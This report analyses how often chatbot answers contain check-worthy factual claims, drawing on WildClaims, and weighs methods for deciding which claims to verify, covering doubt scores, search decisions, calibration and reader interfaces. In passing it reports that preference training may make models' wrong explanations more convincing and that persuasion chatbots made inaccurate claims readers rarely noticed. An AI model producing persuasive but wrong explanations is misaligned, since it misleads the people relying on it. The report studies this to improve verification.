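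VeriScore's claims may have seemed more check-worthy because its instructions call for the details that identify an event, and specific claims are harder to confirm from memory. The short prompt can produce claims that few people would look up, such as that a song exists. But the two samples come partly or wholly from different conversations, so the extractors may not explain the whole difference.

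### Two classifiers with opposite errors

The 121,905 claims were too many to label by hand, so Joko and colleagues had GPT-4.1 judge each one twice, using one prompt based on the early ClaimBuster work by Hassan and colleagues and another based on the work of Majer and Šnajder.

The researchers report precision and recall on the 200 labelled claims, and counts can be calculated from these. Of the short prompt's claims, 40 were check-worthy. The Hassan-based prompt had a recall of 0.900 on this set, so it found 36 of the 40. Its precision was 0.610, so it flagged 59 claims in all (36 / 0.610), of which 23 were false alarms. The table gives these counts for every combination and for a program that flags every claim.

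| Claims from | Classifier | Hits | False alarms | Misses | Right out of 100 | F1 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short prompt | Hassan-based | 36 | 23 | 4 | 73 | 0.727 | 0.479 |
| Short prompt | Majer-based | 23 | 10 | 17 | 73 | 0.630 | 0.421 |
| Short prompt | Flagged by either | 38 | 24 | 2 | 74 | 0.745 | 0.504 |
| Short prompt | Flagging everything | 40 | 60 | 0 | 40 | 0.571 | 0 |
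| VeriScore | Hassan-based | 58 | 18 | 6 | 76 | 0.829 | 0.438 |
| VeriScore | Majer-based | 32 | 9 | 32 | 59 | 0.610 | 0.219 |
| VeriScore | Flagged by either | 60 | 18 | 4 | 78 | 0.845 | 0.478 |
| VeriScore | Flagging everything | 64 | 36 | 0 | 64 | 0.780 | 0 |

Each classifier labelled 73 of the short prompt's claims correctly. The Hassan-based prompt's mistakes were mostly claims it flagged that people didn't think needed checking, and a service that used it would run 23 unnecessary searches. The Majer-based prompt mostly erred by missing check-worthy claims, 17 in all. The Hassan-based prompt has the higher F1 score because it finds more of the check-worthy claims.

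On VeriScore's claims, the Majer-based prompt missed half of the claims that people considered check-worthy. Its F1 of 0.610 is well below the 0.780 for flagging everything, though its kappa shows that it did somewhat better than chance. The Hassan-based prompt's F1 was only 0.05 higher than that of flagging everything. It also avoided 24 searches out of 100, but missed six check-worthy claims.

The Hassan-based prompt erred towards accepting claims, even though one might expect ClaimBuster's public-interest test to reject many claims from private chats. Either the sample contained few claims about private matters, such as a museum's opening hours, or GPT-4.1 applied the test loosely.

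For their main estimate, Joko and colleagues count a claim as check-worthy if either prompt flags it, because this gave the highest kappa. This rule is almost the same as using the Hassan-based prompt alone. On VeriScore's 100 claims, the Majer-based prompt added only two hits, and all nine of its false alarms were also false alarms for the Hassan-based prompt.

### A lower bound

The cautious estimates rely on the human labels, not the classifiers. Joko and colleagues multiply the share of conversations that contain any extracted claim by the share of sampled claims that people judged check-worthy:

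Short prompt: 45.1% × 40% ≈ 18%

VeriScore: 79.0% × 64% ≈ 51%

They describe this as assuming, pessimistically, that no conversation contains more than one claim. The reasoning also works without that assumption. Suppose we pick a conversation at random and, if VeriScore found any claims in it, pick one of those at random. The chance of picking a check-worthy claim is about 51%. Some of the other conversations will contain a check-worthy claim that wasn't picked, so the true share of conversations with at least one should be higher than 51%.

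This argument requires each conversation to have the same chance of being sampled, however many claims it contains. If conversations with more claims were more likely to be sampled, and their claims were more often check-worthy, 64% would be too high for the calculation. Joko and colleagues don't describe the sampling in enough detail to determine whether this happened, but the classifiers' results, described below, give a clue.

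A hundred claims is also a small sample. With x for the share judged check-worthy and n for the number of claims, the standard error is:

SE = √(x(1 − x) / n)

For VeriScore, the standard error is √(0.64 × 0.36 / 100), or about 4.8 percentage points, so a 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to 73% of claims. Multiplying these figures by 79.0% gives a lower bound of between 43% and 58% of conversations. The same calculation for the short prompt gives 14% to 22%.

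How strictly claims are labelled matters about as much. VeriScore's lower bound falls to 40% (79.0% × 51%) if a claim counts only when both of the first two labellers accepted it, and rises to 56% (79.0% × 71%) if one acceptance is enough.

Joko and colleagues summarise the two results as "18% to 51%", but both numbers are lower bounds on the same quantity, so the true share could be above 51%. The 18% is low mainly because the short prompt found no claims in more than half of the conversations. For anyone who accepts VeriScore's extraction and the human labels, the 51% is the one to use, since if at least 51% of conversations contain a check-worthy claim, then at least 18% do.

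### Why the upper figure is probably too high

The 76.4% is the share of conversations (2,291 of 3,000) in which at least one of the two classifier prompts flagged at least one of VeriScore's claims. VeriScore had found claims in about 2,370 conversations, so the selection step ruled out only about 80 of them. The figure is therefore close to an estimate of how many conversations contain a verifiable claim.

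The classifiers flagged 91.8% of VeriScore's claims as check-worthy, while people accepted 64% of a sample of 100. The classifiers flagged 78% of that same sample, so comparing 91.8% with 64% exaggerates how lenient they were.

A simple random sample of all 90,797 claims would be very unlikely to produce only 78, which is about five standard errors below 91.8, so the sample must have differed from the full list. This is most likely because it took one claim per conversation, which gave a chat with two claims about as much weight as one with a hundred. This is the kind of sample the lower bound needs. It also suggests that check-worthy claims are more common among all the extracted claims than the 64% implies, because long, informative answers supply so many of them.

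False alarms have a bigger effect when the question is whether a conversation contains any check-worthy claim. Of the 36 VeriScore claims that people judged not worth checking, the classifiers flagged 18. If they wrongly flag each such claim with a probability of one half, independently of the others, a conversation with n claims, none of them check-worthy, still has this chance of counting as check-worthy:

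1 − 0.5ⁿ

If errors were independent, the chance would be 97% with five claims, and VeriScore found an average of 30 claims per conversation. A conversation full of remarks like "Cows drink water" would then almost certainly be counted as containing a check-worthy claim. The true effect is probably smaller, because a classifier that correctly rejects one obvious claim will tend to reject others like it.

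A stricter rule requires both prompts to flag the same claim. The table shows how much this changes.

| Extractor | Flagged by | Share of claims flagged | Conversations with a flagged claim | Flagged claims per message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short prompt | Both prompts | 32.9% | 31.7% | 1.4 |
| Short prompt | Either prompt | 69.6% | 41.3% | 2.9 |
| VeriScore | Both prompts | 51.0% | 64.0% | 6.1 |
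| VeriScore | Either prompt | 91.8% | 76.4% | 11.0 |

For VeriScore, the stricter rule cuts the share of flagged claims by almost half but lowers the share of conversations with a flagged claim by only 12 percentage points, because a conversation still counts if one of its claims is flagged. The rule may also be too strict, since it found only 30 of the 64 check-worthy claims in the labelled sample.

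Probably between half and three-quarters of these conversations contain a check-worthy claim. Such claims are therefore common in ordinary use, but this share indicates little about how much work checking them would take. The last column, which ranges from 1.4 to 11.0 claims per message, is more useful for that. With VeriScore and the more lenient rule, selection removes only about one claim in twelve.

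### Creative writing and other tasks

GPT-4.1 also sorted the users' messages by task. About 34% were requests for information, 19% for creative writing, 16% for editing and 10% for reasoning. The rest included role-play, planning, brainstorming and requests for advice.

When the short prompt was used to extract claims, 41.3% of ChatGPT's creative writing messages contained at least one claim flagged as check-worthy, about the same as the 41.1% across all tasks. With VeriScore, the figures were 57.7% for creative writing and 70.2% across all tasks.

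VeriScore's result is surprisingly high, since the program found only about 3 claims per 100 sentences when its developers tested it on creative stories. At that rate, at most about a third of 12-sentence messages would contain a claim, and some of those claims would not be check-worthy.

One explanation is that people who ask ChatGPT for creative writing often want something tied to the real world, such as a meeting between knights and samurai. Another is that the extractor sometimes mistook invented events for factual claims, and the classifiers failed to reject them. Joko and colleagues don't report human labels by task, so their data can't show how much each contributed. Their examples show that creative writing can contain claims a reader might believe and pass on. The percentages are less certain because they depend on the more lenient of the two classification rules.

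A labelled sample of perhaps 100 claims from creative writing alone would help check the rate for that category. The rate would fall sharply if most of the flagged claims turned out to be about fictional things, such as the opening hours of a made-up museum.

### Whose conversations, and whose judgement

All three labellers co-wrote the paper, which argues that people receive facts from chatbots even when they haven't asked for any. Nothing suggests they inflated the labels, and the first two worked independently. But people who study information retrieval may be quicker than others to think a claim needs an outside source. Labels from people with no stake in the result would be more convincing, and labels from the users would be better still, since they know what they wanted the answer for.

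The users were not typical either. They found the chatbots on Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models and datasets. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) notes that they were anonymous and probably more technical than most people, and it cites research showing that heavy users dominate WildChat more than they do a random sample of chats with Microsoft's Copilot. One user who gave ChatGPT hundreds of prompts for the same kind of story could therefore skew the figures, especially those for creative writing.

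The chats are also old, dating from April 2023 to May 2024, according to *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026). AI2, the research institute that collected the data, states on its website that the chatbots ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. Current models make fewer mistakes, but that alone would not lower the share of check-worthy claims. Changes in how models write would matter more. A chatbot that gives longer and more detailed answers will make more claims that a reader can't confirm from memory, whereas one that asks what the user needs before answering may make fewer.

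Repeating the study on newer chats would not be simple. A larger release, WildChat-4.8M, runs to July 2025, but *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found huge spikes in the number of conversations late in that period. This traffic did not look like real conversation, so the researchers avoided most of it by using only chats from before September 2024.

The figures also leave out conversations about maths or coding, which make up about a fifth of those in English. Even if none of these contained a check-worthy claim, the lower bound for all English conversations would be 51% × 79.6%, or about 40%. The figures can't be adjusted in this way for other languages, which make up about half of WildChat. The models might extract claims less reliably in some of these languages, and the people who write in them may use ChatGPT for different things.

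### Chatbots that are told to use facts

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* reports a persuasion experiment from July 2026 in which 1,500 British adults each talked to a chatbot about one of 60 policies. The chatbot ran on GPT-5.6 Terra and had instructions to lead with evidence, data and research findings. GPT-4o identified 12,681 fact-checkable claims in 6,324 chatbot messages, or 2.01 per message. The median conversation contained seven claims, and 1,448 conversations (96.5%) contained at least one.

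The 96.5% is most comparable to the shares of WildClaims conversations with any extracted claim, 45.1% and 79.0%. It does not measure the same thing as the 76.4% from WildClaims, because "fact-checkable" means roughly what this report calls "verifiable", and the persuasion researchers did not set aside trivial claims.

Conversations in the experiment were also longer. Participants had to stay for at least two rounds, and the chatbot sent 4.2 messages on average, compared with 2.5 in WildClaims. More messages mean more chances for a claim to appear. If each chatbot message had a 55% chance of containing a claim, independently of the others, at least one claim would appear in 80% of conversations with two chatbot messages and in 96% of those with four.

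More importantly, the participants did not choose what to talk about, and the chatbot was instructed to use facts. WildChat's users asked for whatever they liked, including poems and edits to their own text. The experiment shows how often a chatbot makes factual claims when instructed to, which is relevant to political campaigns but not to everyday use.

Claims per message seem to show the opposite, with 2.01 in the persuasion experiment and 12.0 in WildClaims according to VeriScore. But a chatbot told to argue from evidence probably doesn't make only a sixth as many claims as ChatGPT does in ordinary use. It is more likely that the extractors split sentences differently. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, developed the counting method used in the 2026 experiment and compared it with two professional fact-checkers on 198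 messages. The counts had a correlation of 0.87, so the program and the fact-checkers tended to find more claims in the same messages. Their counts could still differ in size, because a program that always found half as many claims as the fact-checkers would correlate perfectly with them.

Claim counts are safer to compare when they come from the same method. In the 2025 experiments, GPT-4o made more than 25 fact-checkable claims per conversation when instructed to use information, and fewer than 10 under other instructions, such as to tell stories or appeal to the user's values. Message length also matters. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found about 37 claims per conversation when the AI wrote freely, at nearly 300 words a message. When they limited the AI to the length and speed of human debaters, the number fell to about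 12, even though the conversations had almost as many turns.

*Toward Meaningful Transparency* notes that its 2.01 claims per message is almost three times the average of 0.70 in the 2025 experiments. It suggests that the newer model is the most obvious reason, but acknowledges that the comparison was not controlled. The instructions seem a better explanation, because the 2026 experiment used only the persuasion strategy that produces the most claims, whereas the 0.70 is an average over eight strategies and many models, some very small. With that strategy, GPT-4o's 25 claims over a typical seven-turn conversation come to about 3.6 per message, more than the newer model's 2.01.

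Nobody has labelled the claims in these experiments for check-worthiness, but most would probably qualify. The instructions called for information that the user was unlikely to know, so few claims would be exempt as common knowledge. The participants were also poor at noticing errors. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the share of inaccurate claims was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with whether people felt that their partner had lied or made things up.

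## How doubt, stakes and cost decide which claims to look up

Selecting claims by their content can still leave a long list. By the highest count in WildClaims, the average ChatGPT message contained 11 check-worthy claims. A service limited to three searches per message has to choose among them. A good choice depends on how likely each claim is to be wrong, how much harm an error would do, and how much a check would cost. The CheckThat! guidelines account for harm, and *Factcheck-Bench* rates statements by importance, but neither weighs harm or importance against the cost of a check.

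### A simple rule

One approach is to compare the harm that a check is likely to prevent with the cost of the check. Let p be the chance that the claim is wrong, d the chance that a check would catch the error, H the harm if the reader relied on the error, and C the cost. The claim is worth looking up if:

p × d × H > C

This rule and the numbers below are illustrative. Suppose a chatbot tells a parent the maximum daily dose of paracetamol for a child, and tells someone else what year a film came out. Each search, including the wait, costs the equivalent of $0.02.

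| | Drug dose | Film's release year |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of error (p) | 1% | 5% |
| Chance that a check catches it (d) | 90% | 95% |
| Harm if the reader relies on it (H) | $10,000 | $0.10 |
| Harm prevented on average (p × d × H) | $90 | $0.005 |
| Cost of the check (C) | $0.02 | $0.02 |
| Decision | Check | Skip |

The film's year is five times as likely to be wrong, but an error would do almost no harm. The decision would change if a company were about to print the year on thousands of quiz cards. If reprinting them cost $500, checking the year first would prevent about $24 of harm on average.

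Rearranging the rule gives the chance of error above which a check is worthwhile:

p > C / (d × H)

This is about 21% for the film and about 1 in 450,000 for the dose. No model can estimate its own reliability that precisely, so the dose needs a check however confident the model is.

If the program can search only the web, d is close to zero for the claim "I compared several booking sites before answering", so a search isn't worth its cost.

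The rule leaves out the harm a check can do. Suppose the checker wrongly rejects 1% of correct claims, and the reader accepts the wrong corrections. For the drug dose, checking would then remove an error in 0.9% of cases and introduce one in 0.99%. A high-stakes claim therefore needs a reliable source, such as the medicine's official leaflet, and a quick search may not be good enough.

### Measuring doubt by certainty and consistency

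To use the rule, a program must estimate p before looking anything up. In *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency*, Wang, Khalid and colleagues (2026) derive this estimate from the model's own behaviour. Their method, PCC, gives each claim two scores.

The first is certainty. The program asks the model whether the claim is true and adds up the probabilities of the tokens that mean "true" (p_T) and those that mean "false" (p_F):

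certainty = |p_T − p_F|

As an exception, certainty is 1 if the two most probable tokens point to the same verdict. This can overstate the model's confidence. If the model gave 36% to "True", 34% to "true" and 30% to "False", the formula would give 0.40, but the exception would raise the score to 1.

The second score is consistency. The model writes several explanations on the assumption that the claim is true, and several more on the assumption that it is false. Another model then estimates how likely each pair of explanations is to contradict each other:

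consistency = 1 − average probability of contradiction

A model that knows Australia's capital will mention Canberra whether the program tells it to assume that the claim "Sydney is the capital of Australia" is true or false. A model that doesn't know may argue for whichever side it is told to assume. But vague explanations can also get a high score, because they contain too little detail to contradict each other.

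The two scores determine what happens next:

| Certainty | Consistency | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | Give a verdict without searching |
| High | Low | Search for the point on which the explanations disagree most |
| Low | High | Work out what information is missing, then search for it |
| Low | Low | Search in several rounds |

Wang and colleagues chose the thresholds between "high" and "low" by looking at how the scores were distributed, but they don't report the values. They acknowledge that fixed thresholds may not suit other models or subjects.

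The tests of the method used 187 scientific claims written by experts (SciFact), claims written by language models and requiring world knowledge (FELM), and 190 claims that each require several linked pieces of evidence (HoVER). The table compares the method with FIRE, which uses the confidence the model states, in words or numbers, to decide whether to search. Both used GPT-4o, and the scores are F1 for each verdict.

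| Dataset | True claims: FIRE | True claims: PCC | False claims: FIRE | False claims: PCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| FELM | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| HoVER | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.76 |

PCC also did better when both programs used the same search component, so the improvement doesn't come only from better searching.

Although Wang and colleagues present the method as a way to avoid unnecessary searches, they don't report how many it avoided. Measuring doubt also takes work. With five explanations on each side, the model would have to write all ten, and the second model would have to make 50 comparisons, before the program could determine whether to search. For a simple claim, a search could take less work.

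### Whether models search when they need to

Many chatbots decide for themselves when to search. *To Call or Not to Call* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares these decisions with the ones that would have produced the best answers. It considers whether the model would answer badly without help (need), how much a search would improve the answer (utility), and whether the improvement is worth the cost (affordability). The paper covers searches made before answering, but checking a finished claim involves much the same choice.

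In one test, seven models described 500 people, places and other entities taken from real ChatGPT conversations. Each model answered first without searching, then with a required search, and then with the choice of whether to search. Another language model scored the answers for factual accuracy from 0 to 1. The last column shows the score each model would have received if it had searched only when searching improved its answer. The figures in brackets are the share of requests for which the model searched.

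| Model | Never search | Always search | Model decides | Best choice in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.94 (39%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.81 (61%) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.80 (56%) | 0.88 (51%) |
| Qwen3-30B-IT | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.82 (95%) | 0.87 (60%) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 (92%) | 0.85 (59%) |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 (0%) | 0.88 (51%) |
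| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 (100%) | 0.83 (57%) |

Mistral never searched and Llama always did, so neither was selective about when to search. GPT-5.5 searched about as often as it should have, but it scored no higher than it did without searching. It seems to have searched for the wrong things.

Searching also made some answers worse. GPT-OSS-120B answered 150 of the requests well from memory, and forcing it to search lowered its score on 48 of them (32%). Searching improved its answers to 154 (44%) of the 350 requests it had answered less well.

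The hindsight scores are probably too high, especially for GPT-5.5. Its answers vary from one run to the next, so picking the better of two would raise the score even if searching made no difference. Wu and colleagues also had people check only 100 of the automatic accuracy judgements.

Asking the models whether they needed to search was an unreliable way to decide when they should. GPT-5.5 both overestimated and underestimated its need, and it sometimes searched after answering that it didn't need to. For most of the open models, a small classifier that used the model's internal state predicted need more accurately than the model's own answer did. With searches limited to 40% of requests, using the classifier to choose those requests raised Qwen3-30B-IT's score from 0.74 to 0.78. Predicting whether a search would help was harder, because that also depends on what the search finds.

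Even the best choice of which claims to look up, made in hindsight, would not satisfy the expected-harm rule, because the study's accuracy score does not measure harm, and a wrong drug dose lowers the score no more than a wrong release year does.

### When a model is confidently wrong

The main objection to skipping checks when doubt is low is that a model can be confidently wrong. If it has learned a false claim from its training data, it may assign that claim a high probability and give answers consistent with it, so PCC would skip the search.

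Results on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, show that a model's doubt is useful but unreliable. According to OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, o4-mini declined to answer 1% of the questions and got 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52% and got 26% wrong, and it answered almost as many correctly (22%, compared with 24% for o4-mini). Its doubt prevented many errors, but it was still wrong on more than half of the questions it answered (26 out of every 48).

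OpenAI reports that the larger gpt-5-thinking, also without web access, answered 55% of the questions in this test correctly and 40% incorrectly. It declined only about 5%, so 42% of the answers it gave were wrong. Error rates are far lower in everyday use, but these results show how often a model can be wrong when it answers rather than declines.

PCC's scores lead to a similar conclusion. Wang and colleagues measured expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, for five models on the three datasets. The averages over all 15 combinations are:

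| Measure of confidence | Average calibration error |
|---|---|
| Confidence the model states | 0.34 |
| Certainty | 0.32 |
| Consistency | 0.23 |
| PCC (certainty and consistency combined) | 0.23 |

PCC was better calibrated than stated confidence in all 15 cases, but consistency alone was better calibrated than PCC in nine of them, so adding certainty seems to help calibration little. A typical gap of 23 percentage points is also much too large for deciding whether a drug dose is safe to leave unchecked.

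Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, tried using confidence to warn readers. They ranked a model's answers by its confidence and rewrote the least confident ones to sound uncertain. Other language models then judged whether each answer was right. The best results usually came from rewriting either all the answers or none, and the gains were small. If confidence tracked error well, rewriting only the least confident answers should have helped most.

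Whether an imperfect signal is good enough depends on the stakes. Suppose 50 of 1,000 claims are wrong, and the model flags 200 as doubtful, including 35 of the wrong ones. Skipping the other 800 avoids 80% of the searches but misses 15 errors, so 1.9% of the skipped claims are wrong. That error rate is well below the 21% threshold for the film's year but thousands of times the threshold for the dose.

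A service should consider the stakes first and skip checking a low-doubt claim only if an error would do little harm. It could also check a random sample of the claims it skips to find out how often the model is confidently wrong.

### What readers want to check first

The person reading an answer often has more information than the chatbot about what is at stake. For *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 12 daily chatbot users to read three long answers each and mark anything they doubted. The participants wanted to see the most uncertain parts, or those most worth checking, first, and didn't want to investigate everything they doubted. One said he would just keep a doubtful point in mind if it was hard to verify and made little difference to his understanding of the text.

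Exact names, dates and numbers made participants suspicious, and they also found these the easiest to look up. When they doubted a whole passage, they rarely checked it claim by claim. They preferred to ask for a new version, compare the passage with another model's answer, or ignore it.

Mei and colleagues then built U-Lens, which marks doubtful parts of an answer, ranks them by priority, and explains what might be wrong with each and how to check it. They compared it with a simpler display that labelled every sentence as having low, medium or high support. Eighteen people used each display once, on different answers. Participants had five checks per answer and had to prepare the text for a teammate.

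| | Sentence labels | U-Lens |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the whole task | 28.8 minutes | 22.3 minutes |
| Checks spent on text without errors (out of 5) | 1.75 | 0.13 |
| Correct judgements after checking | 62.5% | 72.5% |
| Quality of the note to the teammate (0 to 5) | 2.75 | 3.59 |

All the differences were statistically significant except the one in correct judgements. Both displays used the same program to estimate doubt about individual sentences, so the improvement probably came from the ranking, the more precise marking and the explanations. However, the researchers avoided answers with very few errors. In a more accurate answer, more of the checks would find nothing wrong.

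Participants using U-Lens almost always checked text that contained an error, but they judged only 72.5% of the items correctly. This suggests that people may miss about a quarter of errors even when they check the right text, so the 90% chance of detection in the drug-dose example may be too high for a human check.

U-Lens ranks words, sentences and passages by how likely they are to be unsupported, without considering how much harm an error could do. A doubtful film date could therefore appear above a slightly less doubtful drug dose. Readers could correct the order, but only for claims on the list. One participant said that if U-Lens didn't mark a sentence containing an error, there was "no way I would verify that sentence". Mei and colleagues don't report how many errors participants missed in unmarked text.

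### Whether explanations help readers find errors

Without a ranked list, a reader might use the chatbot's explanation to decide whether an answer needs checking. Zhu and colleagues tested this with 19 undergraduates and 40 competition maths problems. Each student judged eight answers without an explanation and eight others with one. They were right 83.6% of the time without explanations and 80.9% with them, a difference of about four judgements out of 152 in each condition. The explanations didn't improve accuracy, but the study is too small to show that they reduced it.

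For larger tests, the researchers used language models as raters. They sorted answers into four groups, by whether the answer was right and whether a rater could judge it correctly without the explanation. They then averaged the raters' accuracy with the explanation across the groups:

v = (v₁ + v₂ + v₃ + v₄) / 4

A rater who accepts every answer scores 0.5, however accurate the chatbot is.

More accurate models didn't produce more helpful explanations. Training raised the accuracy of Tulu 3.1 8B, a small open model, by as much as 56 percentage points on school maths problems but hardly changed how helpful its explanations were. One stage, which trains a model towards preferred answers, made some errors harder to spot. Before that stage, raters who saw explanations caught 72% of the wrong answers that raters had accepted without them. After it, they caught 60%. Zhu and colleagues suggest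 that this training makes wrong explanations more convincing.

Across seven models, the more accurate ones tended to score lower. This may be partly because strong models make their mistakes on harder questions, where errors are hard for anyone to spot.

When a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, checked each claim in answers to factual questions and marked the problems in the text, the score rose by 0.03 to 0.09. Rewriting the explanations in a clearer style didn't reliably help on these questions. The raters needed information from outside the original answer, so a persuasive explanation is a poor reason to skip a check.

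### Major and minor errors

Developers' accuracy reports could help to estimate both the chance of error and the harm, if they counted serious errors separately. OpenAI did this to some extent for GPT-5. A grading model with web access looked for major and minor errors in answers to prompts representative of real ChatGPT use. It agreed with human judgements of whether claims were correct 75% of the time, and when OpenAI examined the disagreements, the grader tended to have found more of the errors. OpenAI's chart gives two rates:

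| Model | Claims with a major or minor error | Answers with at least one major error |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% |

The chart doesn't show what share of the errors were major, but most of gpt-5-thinking's were probably minor. Its answers averaged about 7.5 claims, of which 0.34 were wrong. If all those errors were major and fell within 4.8% of the answers, each of those answers would contain about seven wrong claims, nearly as many as the average answer has claims.

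These figures separate major errors from minor ones but don't sort claims by importance, so they can't show how often a model is wrong about things that matter, such as drug doses.

Later figures are hard to compare with these. According to the GPT-5.2 system card, as reported by the website Aigazine, 1.1% of GPT-5 Thinking's claims were wrong and 7.3% of its answers contained a major error. The rate for claims is much lower than in the original chart and the rate for answers is higher, so the test must have changed.

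OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) tests the new model on conversations in which users had reported a factual error by an earlier model. It measures whether the new model makes any error and whether it repeats the reported one, but doesn't mention separating major errors from minor ones. Users' reports show which errors people cared enough to flag, but they omit errors nobody noticed, including many of the confident, plausible ones that most need checking.

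Another option is to sort prompts by their stakes. According to Claimer's *Public evidence library*, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer false claims than its predecessor on high-stakes prompts about medicine, law and finance. This figure is closer to what the expected-harm rule requires, but a relative reduction doesn't give the chance that a particular claim is wrong. A medical answer can also contain both a drug dose and the year the drug came on the market, and only an error in the dose could hurt the patient.
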